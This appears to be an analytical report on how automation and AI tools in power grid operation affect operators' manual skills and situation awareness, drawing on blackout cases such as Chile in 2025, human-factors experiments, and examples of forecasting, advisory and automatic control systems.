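The state estimator and contingency analysis stop working without SCADA data. This matters little at first, when hardly any of the network is live, but it matters more once operators start joining islands. Some companies said they might keep the islands apart for longer to avoid a second collapse. One company was planning a model that staff would update by hand every several hours, whereas contingency analysis usually runs every five minutes.

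The companies were more worried about staffing and communications than about workers forgetting techniques. They expected to send line-maintenance and construction workers to monitor substations, a job those workers don't usually do. They doubted that mobile networks would cope with the traffic after a large blackout, and satellite phones have limited capacity and an awkward delay. Substation batteries might also run down before crews finished.

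These answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because FERC chose companies it regarded as competent and experienced in severe storms or blackouts, and relied on their own documents and statements. Most of the companies had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. The few that had done so found things to fix, including the forms field staff used to record meter readings.

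The eight companies' answers support part of the SANS warning, since all eight expected manual restoration to be slower. But each company was comparing its own restoration with and without its tools. To find out whether more automated companies recover more slowly, researchers would need to compare similar outages at companies with different amounts of automation. Differences in staffing, geography and damage would still be hard to separate from the effect of automation.

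### Chile, 25 February 2025

Chile later experienced almost exactly what FERC had asked the American companies to imagine. The national coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), traces the blackout to a double 500 kV line carrying about 1,800 megawatts from north to south. The line had no fault, but one of its protection functions was inactive because a communications module had failed. During an attempt to restore the communications channel, the function came back and opened the breakers, an automation surprise that the line's owner described as unexpected and unforeseen.

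The grid split in two. The southern part collapsed within about five seconds because its frequency fell too fast, and the northern part collapsed about four minutes after the split because its voltage rose too high. The blackout cut off all 11,066 megawatts of the country's demand.

The blackout also cut power to the Santiago building that housed the main control system of Transelec, Chile's largest transmission company. In a letter to the coordinator a week later, Transelec (2025) explained why none of its backups took over. The batteries could not keep the SCADA system running. The emergency generator did not start because its automatic controller had a fault. Staff at a second control centre could not restart the SCADA software and had to call its manufacturer in the United States.

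| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:15:41 | The 500 kV line disconnects |
| 15:16 | Transelec's control building loses power, and with it SCADA and the direct telephone lines |
| 15:20 | Staff begin starting the emergency generator by hand and restore part of the building's supply |
| 16:37 | First recorded call on the direct line to the coordinator |
| 17:39 | SCADA is working and connected to the coordinator again |
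| 17:55 | The direct telephone lines are fully restored |
| Midnight | About 90 per cent of consumption is back |

The midnight figure is the coordinator's, as reported by La Página. DNV's *Power Markets Weekly* put the full recovery at more than ten hours.

Transelec and the coordinator disagree about how much the loss of SCADA contributed to that. Transelec denies that the loss delayed the restoration. Its crews were already at the substations, used the local controls and connected several power plants before SCADA returned. The company kept in touch with the coordinator by mobile and satellite phone, and it points out that full supply came back hours after its SCADA did. According to Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile*, the coordinator's president confirmed the day after the blackout that failures of remote control and of the computer system had slowed the recovery.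 DNV reports the coordinator's view that Transelec's SCADA failures had made a fast reconnection impossible.

Transelec's argument about timing is not conclusive, because restoration proceeds in sequence and a slow start delays everything that follows. SCADA was out for two hours and 23 minutes, and the country took nearly nine hours to recover 90 per cent of its consumption. If the crews had achieved nothing without SCADA, its loss would have delayed the recovery by roughly two hours and 23 minutes, perhaps more if substation batteries ran down in the meantime. They did achieve something, so the real delay was probably shorter. Velar, in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, adds that several control systems used for regional restoration failed and that several black-start plants could not synchronise with the grid. The plants' failure would have delayed the recovery even if the displays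 had worked perfectly.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* reports that the Chilean regulator brought charges against the coordinator and eight electricity companies in August 2025. It also quotes an audit commissioned by the coordinator, which concluded that the required tests would have revealed the weaknesses in the control building's power supply.

Chile took longer to recover than the Ukrainian companies, but this is weak evidence about automation, because Chile had to restart a national grid while the Ukrainian companies had to reconnect to a live one. In both cases, field crews could still work a substation by hand. The problems people reported were with batteries, software and telephones. Nobody measured anyone's skill in either case, and neither case shows what control-room operators could still do without their usual tools.

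### What operators expect to lose

The evidence on deskilling that is closest to grids comes from interviews and questionnaires. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 specialists in the Nordic countries for about an hour each. Eleven worked with nuclear plants, three with transmission grids and two with a mixture. Seven of the 16 had been operators. Of the 16, eleven thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and six were concerned about maintaining skills and knowledge.

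The interviews suggest that future operators may never learn some manual skills, a problem that practice alone would not address. Most operators at today's nuclear plants start as technicians in the plant and work their way up to the control room. Five of the nuclear specialists discussed how future operators would learn, and what they might find hard to learn, if they mainly supervised software. Refresher training would not prepare operators for a job they had never done by hand, because it maintains skills they already have.

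Two of the three grid specialists welcomed automation because the grid is becoming harder to predict, and said that balancing was already partly automated. They also saw a need for a strategy for taking back control.

The researchers then surveyed control-room staff at Nordic grid operators, and fifteen people responded (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*). Respondents said that a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they considered automation essential. They were concerned about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, partly because earlier tools had been too numerous or out of date.

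These studies record what people expect and feel, but did not test whether anyone's skill had changed. The samples are small, some interviewees were found through personal contacts and recommendations, and only three of the 16 worked solely with grids. The answers also don't fully fit the usual account of deskilling, because the operators had more to do than before. Svensson (2025) writes in *Being in Control* that the work has shifted from monitoring to action for now, and that automation is likely to make it more passive later.

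One such change was already under way in 2025. Nordic grid operators ordered some of their balancing reserves mainly by telephone, and they were introducing a system to activate those reserves automatically. Researchers could use this change to measure deskilling directly. They could test the same operators on manual balancing in a simulator, before the change and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with colleagues who still do the job by telephone.

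### How quickly practice disappears

A simple calculation shows why a very reliable controller could cause a problem that a moderately reliable one does not. Suppose 25 control-room operators share 300 manual interventions a month, and automation takes over more and more of that work.

| Share automated | Interventions left per month | Per operator per month | Average gap for each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
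| None | 300 | 12 | 2.5 days |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 1.2 | 25 days |
| 99 per cent | 3 | 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.3 | 0.012 | About 7 years |

When 90 per cent of interventions are automated, each operator still intervenes about once a month. Automating nine-tenths of the rest lengthens the average gap to eight months. If the remaining interventions fall at random, almost half of the operators will have had none in the past six months, and about a quarter will have had none in a year.

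For comparison, American airline pilots need at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days to fly passengers. An operator in the 99 per cent case would average about one intervention every 270 days. The tasks are not equivalent, but the difference in frequency is large.

The table also doesn't separate easy interventions from hard ones. Automation usually takes the routine cases first, so the three left each month are probably the difficult ones. A grid operator could assign them all to five specialists, who would each get one about every seven weeks. But five people can barely staff one desk around the clock, and the other 20 would get no practice.

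The calculation gives the amount of practice and cannot say how much skill survives on it. That depends on how fast the skill fades.

### What pilots and doctors have lost

Researchers in aviation and medicine have measured performance directly. Gan and Gan (2026), an economist and an AI safety researcher, review this work in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. One of their sources, a 1998 study by Arthur and colleagues, found that people lose unused skills faster when the task is cognitive or demands accuracy than when it is physical.

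Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among airline pilots in 2014. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their aircraft-control skills better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. The finding does not show how quickly either kind of skill fades, so a grid operator cannot use it to decide how often to retrain.

Manual work on a grid also comes in two kinds. Closing a breaker at a substation is largely physical and follows a procedure, and the crews in Ukraine did this successfully. Control-room operators must decide which breakers to close and in what order, and work out the effect on the rest of the network. If operators lose skills in the same way as the pilots, that ability would fade first. A successful recovery by field crews could then give a misleading picture of how well the control room would cope.

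In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reported a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is a reason not to rely on veterans to take over just because they once did the job every day. Random selection makes the sample more representative, but the pilots were not assigned to fly more or less, so some of the difference could come from the kind of pilot who gets, or seeks, more practice by hand.

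The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at several centres that began using an AI system to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of cases before it arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

The doctors did worse at the same task once the aid was gone, which looks very much like what would worry a control room. But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. The doctors might also have become used to waiting for the system to mark something, and searched less actively without it. If so, they would still have the ability, and a reminder or a few unaided sessions might restore their detection rate. A real loss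 of skill would take longer to repair, but would lower the detection rate in the same way.

These studies indicate that deskilling on grids is likely wherever automation takes over a whole mental task for months or years, but they do not support a numerical estimate. A colonoscopy involves one doctor and one patient, whereas control-room operators work in teams and can consult procedures and neighbours. Teamwork could compensate for some individual loss of skill, but it could also hide that loss until the one person who still remembers how to do the task is off duty.

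### Why a good tool can leave people less prepared

An organisation can let skill decline without being careless. Gan and Gan model a company whose staff use an automated checker to help them find errors. The better the checker works, the less an extra hour of human practice adds on an ordinary day, so a company that minimises its expected costs will pay for less practice.

In the model's numerical example, a company with a highly informative checker finds 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, and one with a poorer checker finds 86.8 per cent. When the checker first fails, the company with the better tool, which has kept no routine practice, finds 21.5 per cent of errors, and the other finds 75 per cent. These figures come from the model's assumptions and describe no real organisation. The reasoning applies fairly well to grids if people's skill is partly redundant while the automation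 is running. It would be wrong for a tool that makes expert judgement more valuable, a possibility the model allows for.

Retraining people after the automation has failed does not solve the problem, because training takes time to work. If new training needs four periods to take effect and people lose a tenth of their ability in each period, a company that must never fall below a certain level of ability has to start about 37 per cent above it. In Ukraine, training could have helped the companies during the weeks of constrained operation, but the crews had to restore supply within hours, using the ability they already had that afternoon.

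### What refresher and simulator training can preserve

The case for refresher training is good, though much of it is indirect. A 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, found that retention in safety-critical professions depends on the quality of the initial training, on practice or refreshers, and on how complex the task is. McGaghie and colleagues found in 2011 that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional medical education. The result for airline pilots also supports refreshers, because recent practice mattered more than long experience.

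The medical result covers specific skills and is more about learning them than keeping them. A simulator can give an operator a hundred overloaded lines to relieve, but it is less clear that it can supply the variety of odd cases that come up in years of ordinary work. Gan and Gan argue that this has to be assessed task by task, and that the number of course hours is no evidence of skill.

A first step would be to record how much practice control-room staff get at running the grid by hand. Even aviation has struggled to keep track of this kind of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to tell how often they did. A grid operator could keep such a record fairly easily, because control rooms already log switching instructions.

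The American exercises described by FERC come closest to training for manual fallback on a grid. Control-room operators usually rehearse restoration on a simulator that reproduces their normal displays and controls, so they practise restarting the grid with tools that may not work in a real blackout. FERC suggested running the same simulator with remote control and monitoring switched off. Trainees would give each instruction by voice, and support staff would enter it into the simulator to see whether it worked.

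Companies that had tried exercises without SCADA found them useful for setting priorities for scarce crews and coordinating the extra people involved. One decided to add periodic refreshers for field staff who do not normally monitor substations. Another had made videos of particular substations for people who might have to work there without knowing the site. These reports describe what the companies learned from the exercises, but do not show how well anyone performed six months later.

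Exercises should also include the equipment that manual fallback depends on, because in Chile the crews could still operate the substations but the backups failed. Eight years earlier, FERC had asked American companies about losing SCADA during a blackout, so planners could have imagined such a failure.

The amount of training looks manageable for the 25 operators in the example. At 99 per cent automation they share three real interventions a month, so 22 simulated ones would bring the average back to one each. Restoring the original 12 each would take 297 simulated interventions a month, which would recreate most of the workload that the automation removed. A grid company could test whether one a month is enough by giving its operators an unannounced exercise with the automation switched off, some months after their last training, and comparing the results with their earlier ones.

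## Experiments on automation and operator awareness

Operators lose skills over months or years, but they can lose track of a process within minutes, so psychologists can study the loss of awareness in a single laboratory session. Since the 1990s they have done this mostly with students and simplified versions of real tasks. On average, these experiments found that people with more automation know less about the process and cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers who tested crews of licensed nuclear operators did not find this. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the laboratory results apply to real control rooms, and partly about what counts as awareness.

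### Measuring what an operator knows

A common method is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators questions. The questions can cover each of Endsley's three levels, from which line is out of service to what would happen if another one failed. This tests what operators know at that moment, but it interrupts their work, and experts tend to dislike it.

Some researchers leave the displays on and question operators while they work. This suits the view that awareness includes knowing where to find a fact, as well as remembering it. Others infer awareness from mistakes. If an operator follows a wrong recommendation or misses a fault that the software failed to report, these researchers conclude that the operator did not realise what was happening. That conclusion can be wrong, because an operator may know the state of the process and still defer to the software.

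An experiment's result can depend on how it measures operator awareness. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the Harding–Chamberlin line was out of service. They would surely have scored well on a questionnaire about the line's importance, but a question about its current state would have revealed the problem.

### Students and a failing expert system

In a much-cited 1995 experiment, researchers gave students a navigation task and an expert system, software that recommends decisions. They varied how much control the students kept, from doing the task themselves to leaving it to the software, with levels in between. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide alone.

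Students who had given up more control knew less about the situation and took longer to decide after the failure. Those who kept some control did better than those who kept none. The students did not differ significantly in how hard they felt they were working, so workload does not obviously explain the result. The researchers pointed to a shift from active to passive processing, since people have to work through the information to make a decision but not to watch one being made.

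The students had only just learned the task and had nothing else to do, which makes the comparison easier to interpret but leaves open how experienced staff would respond. Results also differed between laboratories. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested thirty people on a control task and found that awareness tended to be higher with more automation.

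### Eighteen experiments together

A 2014 meta-analysis combined the results of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation, a measure based on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of a stage, or if it also takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The main finding was that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

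| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These are rank correlations. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 means that every increase went with a lower one, and 0 means there was no consistent direction. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts worked from whether each difference was statistically significant and counted non-significant differences as ties. A correlation of −0.34 therefore means that performance after a failure tended to get worse as automation increased, but it does not measure how much worse and should not be read as a 34 per cent drop.

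The benefit of automation is better established than its drawbacks. The analysts used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of about 0.03 for performance after a failure and 0.05 for awareness. Two-sided tests, which also allow for an improvement, would double both p-values and put them above the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

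The most striking result comes from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. On a grid, contingency analysis belongs to the first group and an AI assistant to the second, so the finding would matter a great deal if it held there.

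The evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating is thinner than it seems. Judging by the published table of results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin laboratory of two of the analysts. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three aids for a supervisory control task. People did better with an aid than without one, but after a breakdown they tended to do worse if their aid had been more highly automated. A plausible explanation is that choosing an action forces people to think about the state of the process.

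### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on eight licensed crews of three, who carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant control room. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation from a computerised procedure system. In every scenario, a valve failed to close.

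The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. The data appear to come from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning had reanalysed that experiment in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). Their slides give a p-value of 0.05 for the improvement in awareness, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the meta-analysis's evidence for a loss.

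In the same slides, crews reported feeling further out of the loop as automation increased, which favours the lumberjack effect. This result was statistically clearer than the improvement in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because the crews' measured performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought that was a mistake, since no other questions in the study dealt directly with the disputed effect. Experienced operators may notice that they are close to their limits before their performance declines, though the ratings do not prove that these crews would have failed in a harder case.

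Jamieson and Skraaning also had evidence from an earlier experiment at a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. One slide describes the participants as licensed operators, while another describes them as mostly engineers, working alone and not required to use the procedure system. In 2009, researchers at Halden had also used automation to bring a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts who searched the data found 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, but on closer study they did not find the loss of performance they expected.

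### The objections, and how strong they are

Wickens and colleagues' main objection is that in the nuclear experiment the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, such as recommending a wrong step or becoming unavailable when the operator needs it. A good aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so finding no harm in that case is weak evidence about what happens when the aid is wrong.

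The distinction also applies to grids. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had lost the tool itself, whereas Spain's in 2025 had working tools and a problem on the network. The nuclear result is relevant to a control room in Spain's position, but it is not grounds for reassurance about one in FirstEnergy's.

The experiment also used an unusual measure of awareness, in which crews judged after each scenario which of a set of plant measurements had been important. Wickens and colleagues point out that an experienced operator can answer from general knowledge of the plant, without knowing whether a valve is open or closed. Asking at the end is also a problem because by then a crew may have worked out what it did not understand at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in another experiment. This shows that the answers vary with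 the scenario, but not that they reflect moment-to-moment awareness.

Eight crews are also very few for a claim that no effect exists. If more automation had made seven crews slower and one faster, a simple sign test, which only counts how many crews got worse, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.07, which would not count as significant. An analysis of the actual times could be more sensitive, but only if the differences between crews were small.

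Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether a gain in normal work came with a loss after failures. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their conclusion that designers lack evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider the question unresolved. Given the criticisms, the nuclear study can't rule out a loss of awareness, but the criticisms don't provide the missing evidence that experts suffer one.

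### What might explain the difference

Expertise might explain why some experiments find a loss of awareness and others don't, but the evidence gives this little support. A licensed operator knows how events in the plant usually unfold and can work out its state from a few readings, while a student who has stopped following the screen may be unable to. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides list six experiments in what they consider complex work, including two of their own, and none of the five that measured awareness found a loss. But one of the five had only six participants and another had three in each condition, and neither used people experienced in the task. The meta-analysis also found no sign that expertise changed the results, though it included only three experiments with experts.

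The type of work may matter as much as who does it. Jamieson and Skraaning argue elsewhere that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so adding up results from simple tasks cannot predict what happens in a power plant. A nuclear crew following a procedure still has to read each step, check the plant and talk to each other, which keeps them informed even when software carries out some of the steps. A student watching an expert system may have no reason to look at anything. If so, a study with experts could also find a large loss of awareness in a job where automation left them only to watch.

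Teamwork could protect a crew in the same way, since one member may notice what another has missed. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared teams with individuals while holding everything else constant. Teamwork would also help less where the whole team depends on the same failed tool, as at FirstEnergy.

More automation can also free up attention, which people may use to understand the process or to do something else. Critics of the nuclear study argue that its crews had no competing task, so they could use the time they saved to follow what the plant was doing. In some experiments, awareness improved under automation until the researchers added a second task. However, the meta-analysis found no clear difference between experiments with one task and those with several.

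Both kinds of experiment probably make failures too easy to catch. People are poor at noticing an automatic system's first failure but improve once they have seen one. Most experiments present several failures in one session, and in the nuclear study the crews faced a faulty valve in every scenario. A grid operator might work for years before the first failure.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect also cite a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 per cent of them, the crew was out of the loop or had lost awareness. This is good evidence that trained professionals can have these problems. It cannot show that more automation makes the problems more likely, because the review does not include flights on which automation helped the crew avoid an accident or incident.

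### What grid studies have measured

The three expert groups in the meta-analysis were pilots, air traffic controllers and unmanned aircraft operators, and none came from a grid control room. Most of the evidence from grids is of other kinds, such as the Nordic interviews and Guttromson and colleagues' work on the 2003 telephone calls. Neither group of researchers varied the automation and measured the result.

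Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, worked with utilities in Vermont to study how automation affects operators' awareness. It found that this effect was poorly understood, which fairly describes the whole field.

Of the experiments above, the nuclear one most resembles grid work because it used licensed crews at realistic control desks. It is less comparable when grid operators must make decisions that written procedures don't cover. In 2025, for example, Spain's operators had a protocol for oscillations, but it did not tell them how many shunt reactors to leave connected afterwards. An automated aid that recommended the switching would have gone from analysing information to choosing an action, the step that the meta-analysis identified as risky, and the operators would have had little else to check the recommendation against. Nobody has tested whether grid operators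 lose awareness under those conditions, and the existing results conflict.

### Why a weaker check can still let through fewer errors

Companies often introduce automated aids to reduce human error, as the NASA report *Automation* notes about aviation. Automation bias partly offsets this benefit, because operators sometimes carry out a wrong recommendation or do nothing because the software gave no warning, as at FirstEnergy. As the software improves, operators are more tempted to rely on it in both ways, since checking it so rarely reveals a problem.

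In a hypothetical example of how the two effects combine, a control-room operator checks each of 1,000 recommendations from a tool.

| | Less reliable tool | More reliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 2 |
| Share the operator catches | One half | One fifth |
| Errors caught | 10 | 0.4 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 1.6 |

The operator with the better tool is much worse at catching errors, yet 84 per cent fewer errors get through. Even an operator who caught none would let only two through. Automation therefore makes the control room safer as measured by total errors, even though it makes operators less reliable at catching wrong recommendations. Researchers may disagree partly because experiments on failures measure how well people cope with the errors that remain, while records of normal operation mostly measure how few remain.

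The comparison assumes that all errors cost about the same, but on a grid their costs vary widely. Suppose an ordinary error costs $10,000 because the grid operator has to run a more expensive power plant, and one recommendation in ten million would cause a blackout costing $4 billion, the low end of the American estimates for the 2003 blackout. The better tool is more accurate on ordinary cases but no more accurate on the rare one, perhaps because that case never appeared in the engineers' test data.

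| Expected cost per 1,000 recommendations | Less reliable tool | More reliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors that pass | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Blackouts | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $336,000 |

The better tool lets through far fewer errors but still costs more, because the operator now catches a fifth of the dangerous recommendations instead of half. This result depends on the assumptions. If the engineers had also halved the number of dangerous recommendations, the better tool would be cheaper, at $176,000. Control-room staff therefore need to know which errors an improvement has removed, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

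Errors may also cluster. A tool that averages two errors per 1,000 recommendations over a year might make five errors in 50 recommendations during a storm that has taken out several lines. An operator who catches a fifth of them would miss four in one afternoon, when the grid has the least margin to absorb them. Heavier use can also cancel the benefit of the better tool. If it is so convenient that the control room requests 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, it will make 20 errors and the operator will miss 16.

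A grid operator would struggle to see any of this in its own records. If a tool makes two wrong recommendations in 1,000, a control-room operator who catches a fifth of such errors has a 64 per cent chance of catching neither, and one who catches half has a 25 per cent chance. A log with no corrections could therefore mean that either operator missed both errors, or that the tool made none.

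## AI assistants and AI controllers in grid operation

The clearest evidence of machine learning in grid operation today is in forecasting. Software that advises people is rarer, and the best-documented system that acts without their approval appears not to use machine learning. These differences are easy to miss because companies use the term "AI" loosely and often describe plans and working systems in the same document.

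### Forecasts, advice and action

ERCOT runs the grid for about 90 per cent of electricity demand in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists dozens of possible uses, but the tools it describes as working are forecasting tools. They predict how much energy the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. They average the predictions of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

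Averaging helps when the models err in different directions. If all seven receive the same bad reading, they may all be wrong, as the three power calculations at the Florida plant were in 2019. People can also rely too much on a forecast, even though it sends no commands. Suppose it shows batteries holding 2,000 megawatt-hours before the evening peak when they hold only 1,000. At an output of 1,000 megawatts, they would run out after one hour instead of two, and a control-room operator who trusted the forecast would need another plant an hour earlier than planned.

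ERCOT's list of current AI uses also includes a tool for finding bad input data behind odd market prices, though ERCOT describes it as still in development. It lists real-time decision support only as a potential use, and suggests that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could recommend emergency actions such as load shedding. In the same paper, ERCOT warns that the models' probabilistic output limits their reliability in critical applications, and that few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools.

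At least one European control room has an AI-based tool that advises its operators. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed by a transmission grid operator. Some of them work for the grid operators TenneT and RTE, so the claim is not independent. GridOptions searches for several good but different remedies and gives the operator evidence for and against each. This kind of search can work without machine learning, so a tool that its developers call AI may not be a machine-learning system.

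In France, RTE already lets software act without human approval. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes controllers that each cover a zone of about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kV networks. They measure the grid, send corrective orders and measure again within seconds. A central layer plans over a longer period and sets their targets.

These controllers use model predictive control. Each has a model of how every possible order would change the flows. It predicts the next few moments, picks the cheapest orders that keep the lines within their limits, sends the first of them, then repeats the process with new measurements. For example, a line might carry 110 megawatts when its limit is 100. If each megawatt cut at wind farm A lowers the flow by 0.8 megawatts and each megawatt cut at wind farm B lowers it by 0.4, the controller can cut 12.5 megawatts at A or 25 at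 B. At equal prices it will choose A. People wrote the model and the limits, so an engineer can check that choice with a calculator. The method needs no machine learning, so by Parisot's description NAZA is an automatic controller but not an AI controller.

An earlier RTE design, described in *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, sent orders to batteries and power plants every five seconds. It had no forecast, so a separate scheduler had to prepare for trouble, for instance by emptying a battery in advance.

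NAZA still matters for human oversight because France is planning its network around controllers of this kind. RTE (2025) says it now builds or reinforces fewer lines, accepts that it will sometimes have to cut renewable output, and is installing controllers that can make these cuts across a whole zone. The French energy regulator, CRE (2026), noted that NAZA's deployment was speeding up and estimated that cutting renewable output when necessary had made room for 18 gigawatts of new capacity without new construction, saving €1.8 billion of investment. If the controllers fail, operators will not have the extra lines to rely on, and would probably have to cut output earlier and by more to leave themselves time to react.

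A system in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closer to an AI controller. Its developers reported in 2020 that they had installed a prototype in the provincial control centre that had learned to regulate voltage and reduce losses. It exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes, and they tested it on snapshots of the real grid. Their report makes it credible that a learned program can produce voltage settings quickly enough to be useful, but it does not establish that the program changed the voltage without a person's approval or that it is still in use.

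| System | Role | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and load forecasts | Forecasting | Machine learning | In use in August 2025 |
| ERCOT's price-anomaly tool | Flags bad data | Statistics and machine learning | In development in August 2025 |
| GridOptions | Advice | Search for varied solutions | Deployed, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues |
| NAZA | Action without approval | Model predictive control | In use, with more being installed |
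| Jiangsu voltage control | Proposes or makes voltage changes | Reinforcement learning | Prototype in 2020 |

### How an agent learns to relieve an overload

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. Since 2019, RTE and its partners have run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which such agents operate a simulated grid. The competitions show what a learned controller might do, but are not evidence that one runs a real grid.

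The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the output of every power plant, the demand at every point, the load on each line as a share of its limit, and a list of which equipment is connected to what. It also receives the maintenance schedule and a short forecast.

The agent then chooses an action or does nothing. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, change the output of some plants, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Later competitions also let agents use batteries and cut renewable output. The rules limit how much an agent can change at once and make it wait before changing the same equipment again.

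The simulator calculates the new power flows and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for several steps. If customers lose supply, the run ends. In the 2020 competition, the score depended on the cost of energy lost in the lines, the cost of changing plant output and a large penalty for a blackout. The organisers rescaled the score so that an agent that never acted scored 0 and the maximum was 100.

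During training the agent also receives a reward after each step, which its developers define. A simple method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount γ sets how heavily later rewards count. Suppose the agent rated a switching action at 50, received a reward of 8, and reached a situation where the best action is rated 60. With γ at 0.9, this step gives the action a value of 8 + 0.9 × 60, or 62. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference between 50 and 62, to 51.2.

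A grid has far too many possible situations for a table of such estimates. Developers therefore train a neural network to produce them, so that experience in one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. Some methods adjust the probability of choosing each action instead of estimating its value. Either way, the agent practises on many simulated days, sometimes tries actions that look inferior, and gradually favours the actions that led to high rewards.

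Successful entrants typically combined learning with hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while every line is well below its limit, and tested a shortlist of actions in the simulator before choosing one. An AI controller for a real grid would probably be a similar mixture, so its behaviour would come partly from training and partly from rules that people can read.

### Why its choices are hard to anticipate

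Rearranging a substation is attractive because it redirects power at almost no cost. Many substations have two busbars, which are conductors that lines, power plants and customers connect to. The substation acts as one electrical point when the busbars are joined and as two when they are separated.

In a simple example, a substation has two generators, each producing 90 megawatts, and two lines to a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. Line 2 has twice the impedance of line 1, so it takes half as much power. When the substation's two busbars are joined, line 1 carries 120 megawatts and is overloaded, while line 2 carries 60. An operator might lower a generator's output, whereas an AI agent might connect the first generator and line 1 to one busbar, and the second generator and line 2 to the other. Each line would then carry 90 megawatts with no change in either generator's output.

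The switch also changes what happens after a failure. Losing line 1 before the switch would have pushed 180 megawatts onto line 2, but losing it now cuts off the first generator and leaves line 2 at 90 megawatts. A control-room operator who missed the switch would expect the wrong problem, and would have lost situation awareness even if the displays showed every flow correctly.

Marot and colleagues noted in 2020 that French operators already reroute power by changing how lines are connected, and mostly look for solutions by hand before testing them in a simulator. But the number of options grows quickly with the amount of equipment. If each of n pieces can connect to either of two busbars, there are 2^(n−1) different arrangements, which is 32 for six pieces and 65,536 for 17. Some of these would be useless or unsafe, but nobody can go through the rest by hand during a shift.

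Operators may also struggle to understand an action whose benefit comes hours later. Marot and colleagues observed that solutions are usually judged against a snapshot of the grid, and people have to work out the later consequences themselves. An agent trained on future rewards may rearrange a substation at 14:00, when every line is below 80 per cent, because in training that tended to prevent an overload at 17:00. The display would show no reason for the action. If the operators ask for one, they may get only two estimates, such as 62 for this action and 58 for doing nothing.

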